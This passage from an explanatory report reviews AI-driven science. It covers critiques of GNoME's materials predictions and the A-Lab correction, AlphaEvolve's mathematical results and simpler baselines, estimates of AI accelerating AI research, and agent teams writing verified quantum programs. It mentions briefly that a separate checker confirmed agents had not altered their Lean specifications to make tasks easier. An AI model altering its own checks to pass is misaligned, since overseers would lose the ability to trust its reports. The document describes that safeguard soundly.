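Szymanski and colleagues published an *Author Correction* in *Nature* in 2026, explaining that they had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and re-analysed the other 40 successes by hand, confirming 36 and finding four inconclusive. The corrected result is 36 of 57 targets, or 63%.

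The correction withdraws the main claim critics disputed, that the materials were new. It remains disputed whether the robots made the intended materials. The corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, whereas Leeman and colleagues regard it as a different material from the one predicted. The laboratory is still a useful achievement in automation because it can make a majority of its targets, by the paper's definition, with little human help.

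### What critics found in GNoME's list

Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined GNoME's predictions in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024). They read the first 250 of the 2,047 entries in an online showcase, drew ten at random from the full list of 384,870, and compared the symmetries of the crystals in the full list with those of known crystals. They reported "scant evidence for compounds that fulfill the trifecta of novelty, credibility, and utility".

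Some of the list's problems are obvious. It includes 18,138 compounds of radioactive elements such as promethium, actinium and protactinium, and another 23,529 that contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together these make up about 11% of the total. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium, so actinium compounds are not practical for making batteries.

The more serious problem is again disorder. GNoME's prediction for TbSmSeO₂ puts terbium and samarium in separate positions, although the two have the same charge and nearly the same size. At the temperatures chemists use to make such compounds, the two elements would almost certainly mix. The calculation misses this because it describes the crystal at absolute zero, where there is no heat to favour random arrangements. If the two metals mixed, the crystal would have the same structure as a known lanthanum compound, La₂SeO₂.

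This kind of artificial ordering usually lowers a crystal's symmetry, so the effect should be visible in the statistics. The four most common symmetry types in GNoME's list cover about 34% of it, and all four lack a centre of symmetry. Among the 24 most common types of known crystals, only one lacks a centre, and it accounts for 1% of structures. GNoME's partial swaps probably contribute to the difference, since they replace some atoms of one element with another and keep the two elements in separate positions. Merchant and colleagues trace 232,477 of the 381,000 stable structures to such swaps.

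The symmetry comparison is the best evidence in the critique because it covers every entry. The random sample is much weaker evidence because it contains only ten compounds. Cheetham and Seshadri found a known relative for all ten, but the share of the full list with known relatives could still be as low as about three quarters. They also considered the overall compositions credible and expected the list to contain some strikingly novel compounds, although they had not yet found one.

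DeepMind replied, "We stand by all claims made in Google DeepMind's GNoME paper," according to 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*. The company added that GNoME's results included known structures with different elements by design. This is a fair description of the method, but DeepMind thereby conceded much of what the critics meant by a lack of novelty.

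A later mathematical critique came from Vitaliy Kurlin's group at the University of Liverpool, which compares crystals by the distances between their atoms. *Duplicate structures haunt crystallography databases* (Chawla, 2025), an article in *Chemical & Engineering News*, reported that the group had found 1,224 pairs of exact duplicates in GNoME's list, plus 43 triplets and one quadruplet. More than 10% of the stable structures might be near-duplicates of existing crystals. The article also reported calls for *Nature* to retract the GNoME paper.

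The exact duplicates are embarrassing, but they make up only about 0.7% of the list. The 10% figure is harder to interpret because the group's comparison ignores which elements are present. In one example, from the slides *Thousands of exact duplicates in high-profile structural databases* by Kurlin's colleague Anosova, GNoME's LiScPdPt differs from the known crystal HfInCu₂ by no more than a ten-thousandth of an ångström, while atoms are typically an ångström or more apart. To a chemist these are different compounds with the same structure. The result supports the complaint that GNoME mostly reuses known structures, but it doesn't mean that chemists already knew 10% of the compounds on the list.

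The slides also show nine entries with different mixtures of dysprosium, terbium, yttrium and holmium whose numerical data are identical to the last digit. This is harder to explain, because different atoms should settle into at least slightly different positions, and the energy calculation was supposed to let them move.

*Nature* does not appear to have acted on the GNoME paper. In the April 2026 commentary *Duplicate dilemma*, Kurlin describes the correction of the A-Lab paper but mentions no action against the GNoME paper.

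### What counts as new

Two audits from 2026 help to explain how DeepMind could claim hundreds of thousands of new crystals while experienced chemists saw hardly any. Song, Pang and Cheng (2026), in *Probing the limits of materials design via a comprehensive crystal database*, combined 55 databases into one with 14.6 million distinct crystals and looked for GNoME's structures in it. Nguyen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery*, compared a public sample of 5,000 GNoME crystals with the experimental record since 1980. The share of GNoME's crystals that is new depends on the test:

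| A crystal is new if… | Share of GNoME that is new | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| the same crystal is in none of the 55 databases | 96.7% | Song and colleagues |
| experimenters have not reported its combination of elements | 96.4% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| it also has a formula that none of the databases lists | 91.0% | Song and colleagues |
| it also has a pairing of proportions and symmetry that none of them lists | 45.0% | Song and colleagues |
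| experimenters have not reported its proportions, whatever the elements | 23.2% | Nguyen and colleagues |

In the audits, "proportions" refers to the pattern of a formula with the element names removed, so sodium chloride and magnesium oxide are both "one to one". A compound like TbSmSeO₂ can have a new formula and a new combination of elements but still look to a chemist like just a familiar structure with different metals.

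New combinations of elements are also easy to find. 80 elements can form 3,160 pairs but about 24 million sets of five, and chemists have tried very few of those sets. Four- and five-element compounds make up 87.4% of the GNoME set that Song and colleagues audited, compared with 29.2% of their combined database. They also checked nine sets of proposed crystals against the Materials Project alone, a common test of novelty. At least 97.9% of every set passed, including one produced by random enumeration, so passing the test is little evidence of a good search method.

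Neither audit is conclusive. Nguyen and colleagues note that DeepMind did not fully describe how it chose the 5,000 public crystals, so their percentages may not hold for the whole list. The fourth test in the table looks for a match in proportions and symmetry, which does not prove that two crystals have the same structure, so the share of crystals with new structures may be higher than 45%.

Merchant and colleagues had made the stronger claim that they had found more than 45,500 new "prototypes", or basic structural patterns. But software that classifies crystals by symmetry can count an ordered version of a known disordered crystal as a new prototype. In *New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight*, Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that AI has so far produced new compositions within known structural families but no truly new structures. They found a new structure type, in GdNiSn₄,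 by ordinary exploratory chemistry. Two leading generative models, which propose crystals directly, failed to reproduce it within the number of attempts allowed, although it consists of two familiar units stacked together.

Song and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison in which plain ion exchange, swapping ions in known compounds, outperformed four generative techniques at producing stable crystals. GNoME's main method was itself a refined form of swapping, so the result doesn't count directly against it. The result does suggest that GNoME's advantage came less from the originality of its proposals than from a network that could screen a billion of them with little computation.

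### From prediction to material

The best recent laboratory test of such predictions is *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Florida. The team chose 34 three-element compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly so, and tried to make them by melting the elements together in an electric arc. The compounds came from the Materials Project and two similar databases, so the study tests GNoME's general approach rather than its own list.

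Only six of the 34 formed a predicted structure. Two of these were already known, and a third had a structure type already known in the same chemical system, which left three clearly new compounds. Another sample crystallized in an unreported structure, but not the predicted one. Ten targets formed disordered versions of the prediction, as Cheetham and Seshadri would have expected, and most of the rest broke up into several compounds. Some of the targets that failed with arc melting might succeed with another method. Even so, three in 34 is far below the 80% hit rate that GNoME achieved against its own calculations.

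Choosing targets well makes a large difference. In an earlier study that Di Gianluca and colleagues review, chemists restricted themselves to one well-understood family of compounds and made 15 of the 16 they tried, all in the predicted structure. Another group tried 15 predicted sulfides and selenides and made none. Among candidates already close to the hull, a better score doesn't necessarily help. Szymanski and colleagues found no clear relation between a target's calculated stability and whether A-Lab could make it. The most common reason for failure was that the reactions were too slow, which can't be predicted from the energy of the finished crystal.

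A-Lab took 17 days to work through 57 targets. At that pace, one such laboratory would need about 310 years to try making every crystal on GNoME's updated hull once, and each crystal it made would still need testing for practical use. This illustrates the bottleneck objection, because GNoME made crystal prediction, which had been slow and expensive, much faster, but mostly added to the backlog of crystals waiting to be made and tested.

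It is also unclear whether a shortage of candidates was holding the field back. Schoop told 404 Media that chemists knew the properties of only a fraction of the roughly 50,000 inorganic crystals they already had. Similarly, the combined database of Song and colleagues contained values for only 4.5% of the possible crystal-property pairs. For instance, chemists had made a rhenium nitride, ReN₂, and measured its extreme resistance to compression, but none of the 55 databases contained the measurement.

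GNoME's calculations may be more useful than its list of crystals. Merchant and colleagues used them to train models that simulate how atoms move, which can help screen materials for batteries. By late 2026, there was no well-documented case in which chemists had made a material because GNoME proposed it and the material was then put to use. Other laboratories made the 736 matching crystals independently, and A-Lab used DeepMind's data only to cross-check targets from another database.

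## AlphaEvolve and AI-accelerated research, 2025 to 2026

DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve on 14 May 2025. It keeps FunSearch's evolutionary loop but drops most of the limits that confined FunSearch to a few small problems.

### What AlphaEvolve added to FunSearch

FunSearch altered one function of 10 to 20 lines, whereas AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines across several functions, within the parts of a program that the user marks. Its prompts contain earlier programs with their scores, and can also include equations, instructions or a relevant research paper (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The model returns a list of edits. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate many suggestions quickly and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro to generate fewer but better ones.

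These prompts answer Davis's objection that nobody told FunSearch's model what problem it was working on. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve does better as its language model improves, whereas FunSearch gained nothing from larger models. The prompts may also explain this difference.

AlphaEvolve also allows longer evaluations. FunSearch needed a score within 20 minutes on one processor, while AlphaEvolve can use around 100 hours of computing to evaluate a single candidate, after easier tests eliminate weak ones. It can optimize for several scores at once, and a language model can grade qualities that are hard to define in code, such as simplicity.

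AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples from the model, while FunSearch needed millions. Davis thought this was the most surprising advance. Using fewer samples doesn't necessarily mean less computation, though, since a thousand candidates at 100 hours each would take 100,000 hours.

### The 48-multiplication method

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method applied twice. AlphaEvolve improved a program that searches for multiplication methods by gradually adjusting their coefficients, and the improved program found this method. The launch announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports 15 successive changes to the search program. The same approach improved the records for 14 matrix sizes in all.

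Some of the coefficients in the new method involve $i$, the square root of −1. Davis doubted that such a method had much value. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications, so for matrices of ordinary numbers the method could need anywhere from 50 to 144 multiplications, more than Strassen's 49. The objection doesn't apply to matrices that are complex to begin with, because then both methods use complex multiplications.

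The following month, three French researchers removed the complex numbers. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, used the fact that a method can be rewritten without changing its multiplication count. For any invertible matrices $U$, $V$ and $W$,

$$(U^{-1}AV)(V^{-1}BW) = U^{-1}(AB)W$$

One can therefore transform $A$ and $B$, multiply them with the existing method, and undo the transformation. If $U$, $V$ and $W$ are fixed in advance, this only changes the method's coefficients. Dumas and colleagues found a choice of $U$, $V$ and $W$ that makes all the coefficients fractions or whole numbers, so the new version works for ordinary matrices and for blocks. The drawback Davis had identified in AlphaEvolve's version was real but easy to fix.

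The practical gain is still small. The method saves one block product in 49, or about 2%, when used once on large blocks, and any extra additions reduce that saving. When repeated down to single numbers, the version that Dumas and colleagues give first needs about $10.8\,n^{2.79}$ operations. Strassen's original formulas need about $7\,n^{2.81}$, so that version would need fewer operations only for matrices with trillions of rows. Dumas and colleagues also give a rearranged version that reduces 10.8 to 7, but similar rearrangements reduce the operation count of Strassen's method too.

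Novikov and colleagues called the result the first improvement on Strassen "in this setting" in 56 years. The qualification is needed because Winograd's 1968 identity already gave 48 multiplications for matrices of numbers, and Andreas Rosowski's *Fast Commutative Matrix Algorithm* (2019) gives 46, although neither method works on matrices split into blocks. Dumas and colleagues also mention in a footnote that someone had announced a result similar to AlphaEvolve's earlier.

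### Mathematical problems and simple baselines

DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. One improvement concerns the kissing number, the largest number of non-overlapping spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record.

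Davis was unsure how much this mattered to mathematicians. The proven upper limit is 868, so one more sphere closed 0.36% of the gap. He was more interested in the two papers that had reached 592, because they developed methods that might be useful elsewhere. He also complained that DeepMind had listed only the problems on which AlphaEvolve set a record, which made it hard to judge where the system fails.

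A more basic question is whether AlphaEvolve's elaborate search was responsible for the results. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested two much simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems:

- Repeated sampling asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best.
- Sampling in rounds puts some of the programs that ran successfully into the next prompt, but picks them at random, without regard to their scores.

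AlphaEvolve is not public, so they compared these baselines with ShinkaEvolve, a similar open system. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem and used Gemini 2.5 models. Repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sampling in rounds did so on six. Sampling in rounds also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four problems. The table shows five of the nine problems.

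| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Repeated sampling | Sampling in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
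| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

The best published value for the uncertainty inequality (first row) had been 0.3523, and every method lowered it to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, and all three methods they ran reached 0.3482. Restating the problem lowered the value about 20 times as much as the original search had.

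Hints in the prompt also affected results. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes expert advice, such as placing larger circles near the centre. ShinkaEvolve reached its published record in all three runs with this advice, but in only one of three without it.

These results are strong evidence that the details of AlphaEvolve's evolutionary search don't explain its successes. They are weaker evidence that anyone could have matched those successes for $20, because the baselines used newer models than AlphaEvolve had but fell far short of its kissing number result. ShinkaEvolve did even worse on that problem, so AlphaEvolve's lead there may come from a larger budget or from how DeepMind set up the problem. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes another open system, reports that the system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

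Mathematicians who have worked with AlphaEvolve also stress that its results depend on how a problem is posed. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, co-written by the mathematician Terence Tao, applies the system to 67 problems. Gideoni and colleagues point out that, in that study, a good formulation or a hint about a relevant theorem could decide whether AlphaEvolve improved a result or got stuck. According to the launch announcement, most experiments took only hours to set up, but experts in the study *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* spent months refining theirs.

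Tao values the system partly because it lets mathematicians quickly check a conjectured inequality for counterexamples, or get an idea of which object is the extreme case, before they look for a proof. A search method that uses less compute would work equally well for this, so his praise is compatible with the baseline results.

In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to help lower the upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177, a new record (*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, 2026). Researchers had been getting such bounds by solving a large optimization problem. The team first reformulated this problem to run on AI chips, which let them go one level deeper and adjust about 7 million parameters instead of 25,000. This produced 60% of the improvement, and AlphaEvolve produced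 the other 40% by refining the optimization program. The search method clearly helped, but again people had first enlarged the space it could search. In October, *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) reduced the bound slightly further, to 2.371159.

### Uses outside mathematics

At launch, DeepMind reported several uses of AlphaEvolve inside Google. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. It also sped up a kernel, a small and heavily used routine that runs on an AI chip, by 23%. This kernel multiplies matrices during Gemini's training, and speeding it up cut the training time by 1%.

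Davis found these gains impressive, though he had too little information to assess them. He objected to the word "scientific" in the paper's title because he saw no evidence that AlphaEvolve would help any science other than mathematics. He also found no experiments in languages other than Python, but the launch announcement describes a change to a chip circuit in Verilog, a hardware design language.

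A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) gave a longer list of results. It credits AlphaEvolve with cutting certain errors in DNA sequencing by 30%. For simulations on Google's Willow quantum processor, the system suggested circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier ones. The logistics company FM Logistic used it to improve its routes by 10.4%. Inside Google, AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for managing a cache (a small store of quickly accessible data), work that had previously taken people months.

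The company selected these examples from its successes, and it doesn't mention how often AlphaEvolve failed or whether a simpler search would have done as well. Still, the examples from genetics and quantum physics make Davis's view of its scientific value look too pessimistic. They fit better with Simon Frieder's remark, quoted by Davis, that AlphaEvolve would probably be useful only for a "narrow slice" of tasks. In each example, AlphaEvolve improved a program or circuit that a machine could score, and these included software that scientists use every day.

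### Was AI improving itself?

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, and it sped up Gemini's training. On launch day, Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, wrote that the company was using AlphaEvolve to optimize its own AI systems and that the "flywheels" were spinning fast. This was a case of AI improving AI development, and its importance depends on how large the effect was and whether it could compound.

A kernel that runs 23% faster takes 1/1.23, or about 81%, of its old time. If $f$ is the share of Gemini's training time that the kernel used to take, then

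$$f\left(1-\frac{1}{1.23}\right)=0.01, \qquad\text{so } f\approx 0.053$$

The kernel had taken only about 5% of the training time, so even making it instantaneous would have shortened training by only about 5%. Further gains have to come from other parts of the process.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that from 2012 to 2023 the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that pace, the kernel's 1% saving is worth three or four days of progress. The two figures measure slightly different things, because the kernel performs the same calculations faster while better algorithms need fewer of them, but both shorten training.

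The feedback is even smaller, and hardly amounts to a runaway process. If a training run takes 99 days instead of 100, the next Gemini is ready one day sooner. Even if all later work on AlphaEvolve also went 1% faster as a result, finding its next 1% saving would still take 99% as long.

Sceptics can therefore fairly describe the gains as small, one-off and confined to problems that a machine can score, though "one-off" is the weakest of these claims. Google has since made AlphaEvolve a regular tool for designing its AI chips, so it has produced a series of gains, although each is still limited in size. The 1% figure also leaves out the engineers' time. According to Google DeepMind, optimizing a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. If many other tasks in AI research sped up in the same way, the time saved could matter far more than the faster kernel.

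Two months before the launch, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson had set out when such gains would feed on themselves, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assume that AI can do all the work of AI research and that the number of chips stays fixed. More efficient software then lets the same chips do more research. Against this, further improvements get harder to find. The outcome depends on how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Call this number $r$. In a simple version of the model, each doubling of efficiency takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the one before:

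- If $r=2$, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last, and progress accelerates.
- If $r=1$, every doubling takes equally long.
- If $r=0.5$, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and progress slows.

The threshold $r=1$ corresponds to $\varphi=0$ in Aghion and colleagues' equation. Eth and Davidson concluded from past progress in AI software that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. They also thought there might be ways around two obstacles, the months it takes to train a new model and the computation that experiments require.

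AlphaEvolve's single 1% gain doesn't show which side of the threshold AI research is on, because estimating $r$ requires data on a series of gains and the effort each one took. AlphaEvolve also automated only one step, while people chose the kernel, wrote the evaluator and did the rest of the work on Gemini.

By late 2026 there was more direct evidence of acceleration at another AI company, Anthropic. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had access to the company's internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research.

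This effect is far larger than AlphaEvolve's 1%, and makes it hard to argue that AI contributes only marginally to AI research. But a one-time step, such as fully automating half of the work, can also double the pace. The estimate also concerns well-specified tasks, where success is easiest to measure. Outsiders can't fully check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster.

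### General-purpose agents in 2026

Anthropic's speed-up and some of the most important new algorithms of 2026 have no known connection with AlphaEvolve's method. Other important new algorithms from that year use part of it.

In November 2026, DeepMind reported that teams of agents, which are AI models that plan and carry out many steps by themselves, had designed new programs for quantum computers. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026) covers applications that include simulations of fusion fuel and of a drug-metabolizing enzyme. AlphaEvolve usually evaluates a program by running it and scoring the output, but most of these programs are too large for any existing computer to run. The researchers instead wrote a specification in Lean, the language for computer-checked proofs. The agents had to supply a program and prove both that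 it was correct and how many computing resources it would need.

The measure of the computing resources required is the number of quantum bits multiplied by the number of T gates, the resource-intensive operations that AlphaTensor-Quantum had tried to reduce. For the fusion simulation, the agents cut this product to about a twelfth. The main idea was to describe the electrons by their positions instead of their momenta for part of the calculation. The program could then use a physical law that limits how many electrons can be in one place, so it needed far fewer steps.

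The agents reduced the resources needed for another program, which computes the arcsine function, by a factor of 290. In the first stage, they used only circuits that an ordinary computer can simulate in seconds, and reduced the resources needed about 260-fold. The second stage, which relied on proofs, lowered them by another 11%.

This work inherits AlphaEvolve's reliance on an automatic evaluator, and several researchers worked on both. AlphaEvolve searches using a fixed loop that decides which programs go into the next prompt, whereas Shirobokov and colleagues prescribed no such loop. The Gemini 4 agents developed and criticized ideas in teams, kept notes on dead ends in a shared wiki, and met at scheduled online conferences. People still wrote the specifications, and a separate checker verified that the agents had not altered them to make the task easier.

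OpenAI's results have less in common with AlphaEvolve. In August 2026 the company solved ten open mathematical problems with an internal version of Astra, its next major general-purpose model. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at the prices of an existing model. FunSearch's creators had said that their method was not suited to theorem proving.

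The gap is clearest for the matrix multiplication exponent. The record that AlphaEvolve helped to set in August lowered the upper bound by 0.00016. In October, OpenAI lowered it by another 0.12, about 750 times as much, by proving that the exponent is at most 9/4. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, reworked the proof and extended it to other number systems. They explain that it combines many polynomial multiplications, which take little computation, into one matrix multiplication. OpenAI's proof replaced the existing technique, which Dupont and colleagues had optimized further.

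OpenAI's other major result on algorithms concerns the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies. The standard fast method takes about $n \log n$ steps for $n$ data points. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), OpenAI announced AI-generated algorithms in October that need very slightly fewer. Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims…* (2026) reports that on 24 November the company proved that about $n\sqrt{\log n}$ operations are enough in the standard linear-circuit model, and that no method can use fewer. AlphaEvolve's search might in principle have found a faster algorithm, but it could not have proved that no better one exists, because an evaluator can only score particular algorithms.
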